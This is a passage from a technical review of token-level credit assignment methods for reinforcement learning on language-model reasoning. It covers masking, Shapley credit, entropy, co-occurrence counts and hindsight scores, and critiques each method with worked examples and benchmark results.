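| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

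The line that computes the answer has the lowest score. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. I think a simpler explanation is that the next line repeats the answer, 28, so the model can copy it from there when the calculation is masked. Repetition does not explain every score, though, because the 6 also reappears in a later line, yet the line that computes it has the highest score.

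For 3.5% of spans, masking made the answer more probable. Khandoga and colleagues call these spans distractors and consider them harmful, noting that 76% of them came from wrong responses. But about 83% of all the spans they examined came from wrong responses, so distractors were slightly more common in correct responses (4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (3.2%). Distractors in wrong responses are also arguably worth keeping, because they make the wrong answer less probable.

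### Do the controls show a causal effect?

Khandoga and colleagues conclude from the inverted runs that their scores capture "genuine causal structure". The runs with inverted weights scored below ordinary DAPO on all three models, by 1.5, 0.3 and 1.8 points. This is decent evidence that the scores contain something useful for training, but it doesn't show that the useful part is causal.

Any score that ranks arithmetic above headings would probably do worse when inverted. A rule that gives extra weight to every span containing a multiplication sign might have passed the same test. A rule based on span length might have passed too, since longer spans tended to have higher scores (the correlation was 0.56). The random control doesn't rule out these alternatives, because it assigned weights token by token, while the importance weights covered whole spans. Comparing the method with weights based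 on length or on the presence of arithmetic would be more informative.

The padding used as a placeholder is a bigger problem. Masking is a real intervention, since the researchers set the text themselves and change nothing else, but the measured effect always depends on the reference token, which here is padding. Models don't see padding in the middle of a text during pretraining, as Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in the answer's probability therefore reflects both the loss of the span's information and the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. Longer spans also get more padding, which could by itself produce the correlation with length.

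The first line of Oliver's solution suggests that this reaction is large. "Break down the problem step by step" contains no information about the buffet, yet it scored higher than six of the other eight lines. Khandoga and colleagues mention a possible improvement, which is to replace each span with a different line sampled from the model. Each span would then be compared with text the model might have written, though the comparison would still measure a direct effect.

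Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, reran the masking method on competition mathematics and also found a small benefit over GRPO. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the method scored 36.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.9% for GRPO, and 18.4% compared with 17.9% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But SAPO, which changes how GRPO clips its updates and doesn't estimate any token's importance, scored higher than both, with 37.4% on the larger model and 21.5% on the smaller one.

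### Changing the problem instead of the response

In September 2026, Pan, Fu and colleagues proposed SCAPO, a method that changes the problem instead of the response. It is based on the idea that a good reasoning step should not depend on how the problem is phrased. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite each training problem in four ways that keep the answer the same: paraphrasing it, adding small typos, wrapping it in an irrelevant story, and adding irrelevant text at the end.

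The model then reads its original response after each rewritten problem. If a token had probability p₀ after the original problem and pₖ after rewrite k, its drift is:

dₖ = |p₀ − pₖ| / ((p₀ + pₖ)/2)

A token that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 has a drift of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The maximum is 2. SCAPO combines the four drifts into one stability score, u, which tells us how many standard deviations more or less stable a token is than the average token in the group's responses. The token's advantage becomes:

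A + λ · min(u, 0)

Unstable tokens lose some credit, but stable tokens gain none, because a stable token can still be wrong. With λ set to 0.01, the change is tiny. In the earlier group with five correct responses out of eight, a correct response's advantage was +0.77 after division by the standard deviation, and a token three standard deviations less stable than average would get +0.74. According to the formula, the penalty also applies when a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, even though GRPO's advantages are zero there.

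SCAPO used this penalty only for the first fifth of training, but it still outperformed GRPO on three years of AIME problems. Accuracy was 27.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 22.1% under GRPO, and 11.9% for the smaller model, compared with 7.7%. The measurements took only 1.8% of the larger model's training time, because processing a long response takes far less time than generating it.

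Pan, Fu and colleagues also ran better controls. These are the smaller model's average scores on five sets of competition problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.6% |
| SCAPO | 17.7% |
| Same penalties, shuffled among the tokens of each response | 13.7% |
| Penalties from rewrites that change the answer | 11.7% |
| Bonuses for stable tokens, no penalties | 14.1% |
| Both bonuses and penalties | 15.7% |

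Shuffling assigns the same penalties to the wrong tokens and loses about four fifths of the gain, so it evidently matters which tokens are penalized. The rewrites that change the answer provide another check. A token should react to these, and penalizing tokens for doing so made the model slightly worse than GRPO.

SCAPO intervenes on the problem and measures the effect on each token, whereas credit assignment requires measuring the effect of each token on the answer. SCAPO therefore does not estimate a token's contribution, since a token can be very sensitive to the problem's phrasing without influencing the answer, or perfectly stable across phrasings and still determine it.

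Drift may also be largely a measure of uncertainty. Words that signal reflection, such as "wait", drifted 2.7 times as much as the average token, while numbers drifted 0.37 times as much. The preceding calculation often determines a number almost completely, so rewording the problem can't change its probability much. A connecting word usually has several good substitutes. A run that penalized uncertain tokens without rewording the problem would show how much the intervention adds.

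### Steps that back each other up

Masking one part at a time is a form of leave-one-out credit, which scores each part by how much is lost when only that part is removed. As in the buffet example, it can miss a part when another part contains the same information. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a group of cooperating AI agents has a clone. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives them all zero credit.

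Real reasoning contains a lot of redundancy. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct responses from four reasoning models to GSM8K and MATH problems, cut them off after different numbers of steps and made the model answer immediately. On average, the model could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the first step was enough for at least half of the responses.

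A low leave-one-out score is ambiguous because other steps may contain the same information, or the model may be able to answer without any of the steps.

Two small cases show how different rules handle steps that interact. A response has steps A and B. In one case either step is enough for a correct answer, and in the other both are needed. With neither step, the answer is wrong. Sequential credit adds the steps in the order the model wrote them and gives each step the change it brings. Shapley credit averages that change over every possible order:

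| Rule | Either step is enough: A, B | Both steps are needed: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sequential | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Leave-one-out assigns no credit in one case and twice the available credit in the other. Sequential credit always sums to the correct total, but the split depends entirely on the order.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the parts in S are present. For each ordering of the parts, we add them one by one and record how much v changes when we add part i. The average of these changes is part i's Shapley value. It is the only rule with these four properties: the values add up to the total, parts that contribute equally get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome gets zero, and a part's value in the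 sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested the rule on a simulated three-step agent with a known causal structure. The agent fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. After a failure, redrawing both steps would reduce the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, so the total blame to divide between them is 0.91. Redrawing either step alone reduces the chance to 0.3, so leave-one-out assigns 0.7 to each step, or 1.4 in total. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 for each. Shah's sampling method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for the irrelevant third step.

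A drawback of equal shares is that Shapley credit is the same in both cases in the table. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this objection about pairs of identical models. Each model gets half the credit even though we could discard either one without loss. We therefore can't use the Shapley value to determine whether a step was necessary.

In practice, leave-one-out may often be a good enough substitute for the exact Shapley value. *Compositional RL* (2026) computed both for pools of four cooperating models, in 64 combinations of model, dataset and method. Leave-one-out tracked the Shapley value but was nearly always lower. Reasoning steps could behave differently, since a later step often exists only because of an earlier one.

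For the policy gradient, we should let the model write the missing steps itself. Suppose it gets each step right half the time:

| | Success probability at the start | After A | After B | Advantages of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either step is enough | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | +0.25, 0 |
| Both steps are needed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25, +0.5 |

This is sequential credit again, but v no longer treats a missing step as a blank. Step B gets no credit when A has already determined the outcome. Equal credit for A and B may be fairer, but the policy gradient doesn't require fairness, and giving B no credit is correct for training because writing B at that point doesn't raise the chance of success.

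### Shapley credit for language models

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train language models on human preferences. Such training uses a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices, to give each whole response a single score. SCAR divides this score among the response's tokens, phrases or sentences. To find v(S), the value of a subset S of these pieces, it blanks out the rest of the response and scores what remains with the reward model.

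A response with 20 phrases has about a million subsets to score. Cao and colleagues therefore use Owen values, an approximation that arranges the parts in nested groups. To score a part, they consider different subsets of its own group but include or exclude every other group as a whole. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each new part.

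SCAR reached a higher reward than ordinary training on all three tasks tested, which were writing positive movie reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. The models had up to 7 billion parameters. A language model judge rated SCAR's summaries better than those from ordinary training 61% of the time, and its responses to instructions better 56% of the time. Computing values for single tokens took so long that SCAR fell behind a faster method that uses the reward model's attention weights, but when SCAR computed values for phrases instead, it did better than that method for the same GPU time.

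None of these tasks has a checkable final answer, and Cao and colleagues warn that SCAR may not suit rewards that depend only on the answer. If a verifier checks only the last line, v(S) is by definition 1 whenever S includes a correct last line and 0 otherwise, so the last line gets all the credit and the reasoning gets none. Cao and colleagues note that v(S) should ideally be the expected reward when the model rewrites the missing parts. This would fix the problem, but it would bring back the computation that sampling requires.

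### Skill and luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) let the rest of the run change when actions are replaced. Their method replaces a set of actions in a finished run with new ones sampled from the policy, replays the run in a simulator, and compares the outcomes. It reuses the original actions and random events until the replay diverges from the original run, then draws new ones. Each action's credit is its Shapley value over the possible sets of replaced actions.

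Li, Lee and Bareinboim's main example separates skill from luck. An agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines the reward, with one choice earning 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward regardless of the last action. They argue that the last action should get no credit on the luck branch, and that the first action should get more credit in a successful skill run than in a luck run. Among the methods they compared, only theirs met both conditions.

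The ordinary advantage meets the condition for the last action but not the condition for the first. I don't think this is a flaw. If the agent acts at random, both branches succeed half the time, so choosing the skill branch doesn't yet help and its advantage is zero. The Shapley credit for that choice is positive in successful runs, but it also averages to zero when we include the failed runs on the same branch.

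Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that maximizing the total of their credits favors the same policy as maximizing the reward. The credits in a run add up to its actual outcome minus the outcome of a replay in which every action is new. The new actions don't depend on the ones the agent took, so the replay's outcome works like a baseline.

They also make the stronger claim that multiplying each action's gradient by its own credit gives the same average update as the original reward. Their proof deals with the sum of the credits, and the claim fails for individual credits in our example where both steps are needed. In a successful run, their method gives A and B +0.375 each, while the true advantages are +0.25 and +0.5. Averaged over runs, A's credit equals its advantage, but B's is only three quarters of its advantage. This factor depends only on the prefix, so the update for B still has the right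 direction. But the factor shrinks as more uncertain steps precede an action, so the model would learn more slowly from the late tokens in a long response.

The experiments use small artificial environments and no language models. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task, the method beat all the other methods when the rewards were noisy, but several matched or beat it without noise. In a task that requires up to 25 correct choices in a row, it was the only method that still worked beyond short chains. It needed fewer episodes there, but it replayed each one 16 times, so it didn't use less simulation in total.

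Language models easily meet one of the method's requirements, since we can restart a text at any point. But the method helps most when it can cancel out randomness in the environment, and in plain text generation the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. Li, Lee and Bareinboim expect the method to speed up learning only a little in deterministic environments.

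## What do credit signals measure when nothing is intervened on?

Re-running a model or masking its text adds computation to every training step. Many methods avoid this by scoring a response's tokens as the model wrote them. They use four main signals: a learned prediction of success, the association between words and correct answers, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and the change in a token's probability when the model is given the answer or other feedback. Each signal equals a causal effect only under conditions that long responses often don't meet.

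### Predicting success from the prefix

A value network can give each step credit equal to the change in V̂, its prediction of the success probability:

credit = V̂(prefix with the step) − V̂(prefix without it)

A process reward model also scores reasoning steps, but developers train it separately, on labels for individual steps. Shen, Huang and colleagues mention the PRM800K dataset, for which people judged the steps, and Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations.

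Labels from continuations are interventional data, because each one comes from setting a prefix and re-running the model. The trained predictor's scores are still observational, because its output for a new response is roughly the average label of the training prefixes it treats as similar. If the predictor distinguishes all prefixes with different success probabilities, and the labels come from the policy being trained, the change in prediction equals the advantage. Otherwise, it can give a harmless word like "clearly" credit for the good start before it. In VinePPO's tests, PPO's value network was little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps, which suggests that such errors are common.

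Small errors matter when we subtract two predictions. In the earlier 20,000-token response, the root-mean-square advantage was about 0.0034, so a prediction error of 0.05 is about 15 times as large. Errors at neighboring prefixes are probably similar and partly cancel, but the remaining error can easily exceed a single token's true advantage.

The choice of label also matters. Suppose we sample eight continuations after each step. We could label the step with the fraction that succeed, or simply call it good if at least one succeeds. If V is the success probability, the expected label is V in the first case and 1 − (1 − V)⁸ in the second:

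| Success probability before and after the step | Credit from the fraction | Credit from "at least one of eight" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.42 |

A perfect predictor of the yes-or-no label would therefore give the less valuable step seven times as much credit. Human labels also differ from the advantage because people usually judge whether a step is valid, and a valid step can still lower the model's chance of finishing correctly, as in Phi-4's algebra example.

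If training adds up raw step scores as rewards, a model can get more reward by writing more steps. Ten steps that each score 0.9 give a total of 9, while five give 4.5. Adding up changes in the score instead avoids this problem because the intermediate scores cancel.

Some process reward models, such as PRIME, learn from final outcomes without step labels. PRIME's prediction for a response is a sum of log-probability ratios, one per token. Each outcome constrains only the sum, so how the credit is divided among tokens depends on how well the model generalizes from other responses.

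### Words that occur in correct responses

A simpler approach is to count how many correct responses contain each token. *KTAE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this within each group of responses to the same problem and adds a bonus or penalty to each token's GRPO advantage.

In the earlier group of eight, the harmless word "So" appeared by chance in four of the five correct responses and one of the three wrong ones:

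| | With "So" | Without "So" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong responses | 1 | 2 |

KTAE then scores the word as follows:

1. Compute p, the probability of this exact table if the word and correctness are unrelated. Here p is 15/56, or 0.27.
2. Turn p into a strength score, e^(−2p), which is 0.59. If p is exactly 1, the score is zero.
3. Compute the information gain, meaning how much knowing whether a response contains "So" reduces uncertainty about its correctness. Here it is 0.16 bits.
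4. Compute a direction score from the word's share of correct and wrong responses: arcsin √(4/5) − arcsin √(1/3) = 0.49. The full formula also compares how often the word occurs in each set.
5. Multiply the combined strength by the direction, then squeeze the result into the range from −0.5 to +0.5 with a logistic function.

If both strength scores have a weight of 1 and the frequency comparison is left out, "So" gets a bonus of 0.09. This raises its advantage from +0.77 to +0.86 in correct responses and from −1.29 to −1.20 in the wrong one.

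This is a large reward for weak evidence. Step 1 uses the formula from Fisher's exact test, but the standard two-sided test would give p = 0.46 because it also counts the other tables that are no more probable than the observed one.

The association would be a fair estimate of a causal effect if we compared responses with the same prefix and looked only at their next token. KTAE meets this condition at the first token, but it pools every later occurrence of a token in a response. A "cosine" in a good calculation therefore gets the same score as one in a later digression.

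Tokens that appear in every response get no score, because their p is 1 and their information gain is zero, so KTAE leaves their GRPO advantage unchanged. In long mathematical responses, these tokens probably include most digits and operators, even though one wrong digit can determine the answer.

Response length can also confound the counts. Longer responses contain more distinct words, so if wrong responses are usually longer, almost any word that appears in only some responses will be associated with failure. Sun and colleagues report that KTAE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and shortened responses without an explicit length penalty. They attribute the shorter responses to less learning from irrelevant tokens, but confounding by length could also explain the change.

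One advantage of pooling is that it can partly offset a verifier's mistake. In a KTAE example, a correct response received zero reward because the verifier could not read its answer. GRPO penalized all of the response's tokens equally, while KTAE gave positive scores to the words it shared with other correct responses. This bonus is at most 0.5, so it can reduce a large penalty but not reverse it.

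### Uncertain tokens

Entropy depends only on the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(token) · log p(token)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero if one token is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The most uncertain positions often contained words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can take the reasoning in a new direction. The most certain ones mostly completed words, code or mathematical expressions.

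They then trained models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points on AIME 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with all tokens. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

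This was an influential result, but it doesn't show that entropy measures a token's contribution, since the formula never uses the reward. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, explain what entropy does tell us. They consider how much the next-token probabilities would change, on average, if we learned whether the response succeeded. This is the mutual information between the token and the reward:

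I(token; reward | prefix) = H(token | prefix) − H(token | prefix, reward) ≤ H(token | prefix)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty about the token that remains after learning the outcome cannot be negative. If the model is almost certain of its next token, learning the outcome can hardly change its probabilities on average. The average credit at a position therefore cannot exceed the entropy there.

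The limit can be very loose. In the geometry problem, where the model chooses "cosine", "sine" or something else, the entropy is 1.09 if we treat the remaining words as one option, but the mutual information is only 0.08. In the even choice between "So" and "Thus", the entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero.

Entropy also doesn't indicate whether a token helps or hurts. "Cosine" and the remaining words are alternatives at one position, so they have the same entropy, but the advantage is +0.15 for "cosine" and −0.30 for the remaining words.

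The bound is also little help in choosing among uncertain tokens, though it is a good reason to ignore very certain ones. A right-or-wrong reward can carry at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. The entropy cut-off for Wang and colleagues' top 20% of tokens was 0.672, assuming they used natural logarithms. For nearly all the tokens above that cut-off, entropy gives no tighter limit than the one that holds for every token.

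To find where useful updates occur, He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on high-entropy and low-entropy tokens from correct responses, and on high-entropy and low-entropy tokens from wrong responses. With correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024. With wrong responses, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster. These experiments show where updates improve the model, which is related to credit but also depends on how much each update changes the policy. For example, raising the probability of a token that is already at 0.999 changes the policy very little.

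The HAPO method makes GRPO's advantages larger at uncertain tokens and smaller at certain ones, without changing their signs. With the paper's settings, no advantage changes by more than 10%. HAPO averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO, 47.2% for DAPO and 47.9% for training only on high-entropy tokens. The 4.8-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change to the advantages.

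### How often the model forks, and how much it matters

A choice can matter only if the model might choose differently and the alternatives lead to different success rates. Zhao and colleagues, whose method is called CreditFilter, separate these two requirements. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of the success probability across possible next tokens:

ν = Σ π(a | s) · A(s, a)²

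The variance of a quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. If both draws give the same token, the difference is zero. This lets us write ν as a product, C · κ:

- C = 1 − Σ π(a | s)² is the fork probability, the chance that two independently sampled next tokens differ.
- κ is the consequence, half the average squared difference in success probability when they do differ.

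The three choices we have already met show why both factors are needed:

| Position | Fork probability C | Consequence κ | Forking value ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "Thus" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry method | 0.66 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| A minus sign the model writes 99% of the time | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |

Leaving out the minus sign lowers the chance of success more than choosing a poor geometry method does, but the model rarely leaves it out, so little of the variation in success comes from the minus sign's position.

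C can be computed directly from the model's probabilities, but measuring κ requires generating continuations. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured κ once, before training, to look for a pattern they could use instead of measuring it again. They used 3.58 million continuations for 800 responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. When they ranked the tokens in each response from most to least uncertain, κ was roughly flat over much of the range. It was about six times higher in the top 0.25%, or about two tokens per response, and too noisy to show a trend outside the top 20%. The fork probability fell steadily with rank. In a separate set of measurements, it halved about every 11% down the ranking in correct responses and every 16% in wrong ones.

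In correct responses, CreditFilter ranks tokens from most to least uncertain and halves the weight with every 10% of the response's tokens. In a correct response of 1,000 tokens, the 100th most uncertain token gets a weight of 0.5 and the 200th gets 0.25, and no token's weight falls below 0.1. In wrong responses, the weights halve every 14% and have no minimum.

These weights follow the forking value only if κ is about the same at every rank. Even exact forking values would not give the right credit for each token. A token's advantage at prefix s, averaged over successful responses, is ν/V(s), which is 0.039/0.60, or +0.065, in the geometry problem. But 15% of the successes contain one of the remaining words, whose advantage is −0.30. CreditFilter gives those words positive credit too, because it takes the sign from the response's final reward.

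Over three training runs of Qwen3-8B-Base, CreditFilter averaged 86.0% on MATH500, 32.6% on AIME 2024 and 25.8% on AIME 2025. DAPO averaged 78.3%, 22.1% and 16.7% on the same benchmarks. The runs varied a lot, with DAPO scoring between 66.0% and 85.8% on MATH500 and beating CreditFilter there in one run. The models trained with CreditFilter also wrote longer responses and trained on about twice as many tokens as those trained with DAPO.

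Changing parts of the method in single runs gave these results:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| CreditFilter | 87.6% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Random ranks within each response | 84.9% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| Reversed ranks, with certain tokens first | 69.4% | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| Ranks across the whole batch | 82.6% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Token weights without damping | 79.2% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
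| Damping without token weights | 71.3% | 16.8% | 13.8% |

Damping reduces the credit for correct responses to problems the model already solves often. CreditFilter's gains depend on damping, although it is not a form of token credit. How the tokens are ranked also matters, because assigning ranks at random removes most of the gain on AIME 2024.

Ranking across the batch does worse because it moves credit between responses. Long, uncertain responses, which are often wrong, keep most of their tokens, while a short, confident, correct response can lose nearly all of its credit. The older top-20% rule showed the same pattern in DAPO's settings, scoring 19.3% on AIME 2024 when it selected tokens across the batch and 32.2% when it selected them within each response.

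### Reading a token with the feedback in view

Hindsight signals use information that arrives after the response. The feedback scores described earlier are one example. With z as the feedback, a token's score is:

score = log [ π(token | prefix, z) / π(token | prefix) ]

To see what this measures, assume that both probabilities come from one joint distribution over responses and feedback. We can write the joint probability of the token and the feedback in two ways:

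π(token | prefix, z) · P(z | prefix) = P(z | prefix, token) · π(token | prefix)

Rearranging gives:

score = log [ P(z | prefix, token) / P(z | prefix) ]

The score is the gain in information about the feedback. It is positive if the token makes this feedback more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. For example, if three successive parts of a response change the feedback's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, then to 0.25 and finally to 0.60, their scores are +0.41, −0.18 and +0.88. The intermediate probabilities cancel in the sum, leaving log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10. Intermediate terms also cancel when advantages are summed along a response, but advantages measure changes in the probability of success.

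The score equals interventional credit if the feedback is just a calibrated verdict that the response succeeded. Most systems use richer feedback. In Shen, Huang and colleagues' coding experiments, the feedback included failed tests, error messages and, where available, a correct program from the same batch.

Rich feedback can reward boilerplate. In one example, a problem about binary strings, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as highly as the choice of algorithm. A likely reason is that a correct program in the prompt makes common programming words more probable, whatever the problem is.

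Similarity to the answer can also cause errors. *HiMPO* (2026) uses hindsight scores to train agents that write notes for later use. The score can be high for a note that names the wrong entity but is worded like the right answer, and low for a useful preparatory note that is worded very differently.

### Subtracting what an unrelated problem would predict

CREDIT, Shen, Huang and colleagues' method, tries to remove the boilerplate. It keeps the response and feedback but replaces the problem with an unrelated one from the batch. If a token is still probable, it is probably generic. The adjusted score is:

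score − λ · log π(token | unrelated problem, earlier response, z)

Here is the calculation for two tokens with made-up probabilities and λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | With feedback and unrelated problem | Original score | CREDIT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.60 |
| "swap" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.001 | +0.59 | +1.28 |

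The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so CREDIT never lowers a score. It raises the scores of tokens that would be unlikely for another problem, which lowers the scores of boilerplate only in relative terms.

A token can be specific to a problem without helping to solve it, though. In another example, CREDIT gave high scores to the words "people", "bib" and "staring", which came from the problem's story. Restating the story may help the model a little, but the scores don't measure whether it does.

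The experiments compared CREDIT with GRPO and with SDPO, which trains a model to match its own feedback-informed predictions and uses the scores without this correction. The average over four sets of science questions and a tool-use test was:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |

SDPO achieved most of CREDIT's improvement over GRPO. But GRPO used only the reward, while the other two methods also used correct answers or expected tool calls, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit assignment. CREDIT's largest gain over SDPO was on biology questions with OLMo, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, with an uncertainty of more than 11 points on each figure.

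On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, CREDIT scored 49.8% with Qwen3-8B and SDPO scored 48.1%. CREDIT reached 45% after about 25 training steps, compared with 40 for SDPO and 120 for GRPO. CREDIT's extra pass through the model made each step about 1% slower than with SDPO. Larger values of λ weakened the signal and lowered accuracy.

### Weighting tokens by what came later

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, use hindsight to train on one response per problem instead of a group. Their method, HP-RLVR, works like this:

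1. Generate one response and check it.
2. Subtract the average reward of all earlier responses, including those to other problems. This gives the response's overall credit, which can be positive or negative.
3. At each token, compute the model's next-token distribution twice. The first time, the model sees only the prefix. The second time, it also sees the text that followed the token and a short report from the verifier.
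4. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply the response's credit by this weight.

The weight measures how much the later text and the verdict change the model's prediction of a token. This can be large even if the token has no effect on the answer, because later text often reveals which word came before it. The following weights assume that the later text reveals the token completely, or else that the model sees only a calibrated report of success:

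| Token | Advantage | Weight with later text | Weight with the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So", with probability 0.50 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| "cosine", with probability 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The harmless word gets almost as much weight as the useful one when the weight is based on the later text as well as the verdict. Using the verdict alone would separate the two words, but language models may not be calibrated well enough to make such small differences reliable. In either case the weight has no sign, so HP-RLVR, like CreditFilter, takes the sign from the reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that weights based on the finished response can change the expected update.

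They compared HP-RLVR with GRPO on mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Both methods trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on four problems per step, with one response per problem for HP-RLVR and eight for GRPO:

| Task | GRPO time | HP-RLVR time | Speed-up | GRPO accuracy | HP-RLVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 168 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.21 times | 63.07% | 65.73% |
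| Programming | 99 minutes | 68 minutes | 1.46 times | 40.65% | 38.87% |
| ALFWorld | 3,390 minutes | 1,471 minutes | 2.30 times | 65.32% | 62.45% |

The speed-ups are much smaller than the eightfold reduction in responses, partly because HP-RLVR has to score every token a second time. On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, HP-RLVR took 140 minutes, compared with 93 for GRPO.

GRPO was more accurate than HP-RLVR on programming and ALFWorld at all three model sizes, but less accurate on mathematics. Each result comes from the best of four checkpoints from a single training run. The mathematics runs capped training responses at 1,024 tokens, which cut off 42% of GRPO's responses with the 4-billion-parameter model.

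HP-RLVR's one clear advantage over GRPO is that it can learn from a problem even when every attempt would succeed or every attempt would fail. In the 4-billion-parameter mathematics run, almost half of GRPO's groups had identical rewards and so provided no reward signal. But HP-RLVR gets this advantage from comparing each reward with earlier ones, and would keep it if every token had the same weight. Chen and colleagues did not test equal weights, so we don't know whether the hindsight weights help.

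*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested hindsight more directly with an agent based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one training run, the scoring model saw the final outcome and the next observation. In the other, fixed placeholder text replaced both. Both agents solved 77 of 128 test tasks before training. After three updates, the hindsight agent solved 72 and the placeholder agent solved 70. After six, the hindsight agent solved 70 and the placeholder agent solved 72. The test was too short to rule out a useful effect, and only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight run contained both higher and lower rewards.

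## Do observational signals pick out the tokens that interventions pick out?

An observational signal can improve training without measuring how a token affects the answer. To test whether it does measure this, we can score the tokens in a response, change some of them, and see whether changes to high-scoring tokens affect the answer more. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that analyses of token importance can remain correlational if they only rank positions or correlate scores with final answers. Five studies from 2026 go further, but they measure quite different effects.

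### Swapping one token and decoding again

OAR, a method from January 2026, provides the most direct comparison. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July, describes two ways of scoring tokens. OAR-P uses the masking experiment from earlier, but covers one token at a time with padding. With P as the model's probabilities for the answer before masking and P′ as its probabilities afterwards, the token's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

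score = Σ P(answer) · log [ P(answer) / P′(answer) ]

The score is zero if masking the token changes nothing. For a one-token answer, masking changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(score/2), so a score of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. This limit covers only the direct effect of masking, because the text after the token stays fixed.

OAR-P needs a separate forward pass for every token. OAR-G approximates OAR-P's scores with a single backward pass, which training already uses to find how an output depends on each part of the network. OAR-G adds small random noise to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and measures how much the answer probabilities change. It then computes the gradient g of that change with respect to each embedding e, and scores the token by the size of g · e.

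The noise is necessary because without it the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. But it also makes the scores depend partly on which noise is drawn.

Both versions rescale each response's scores to between 0 and 1, then turn them into weights on GRPO's advantage. The weights reduce credit for tokens that score below a threshold and increase it for those above. With a threshold of 0.4, tokens scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 get weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. OAR then divides the weights by their average to keep the response's total credit the same. Because the weights depend on later text, they can bias the average update.

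To test the scores, the researchers sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. In a correct response, they replaced one token with the second most likely token at that position and let the model finish greedily, always choosing its most likely next token. The original token counted as causal if the new answer was wrong. They then ranked tokens by each score and measured recall, the share of causal tokens near the top of the ranking.

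OAR-P had the highest recall at every cut-off, followed by OAR-G, with entropy well behind both. The paper shows recall as curves without percentages, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

OAR-P measures a direct effect, while the test measures a total effect because the model rewrites everything after the swap. The two effects can differ greatly, as they did when a response repeated a side length, but in this test the masking scores still located causal tokens better than entropy did.

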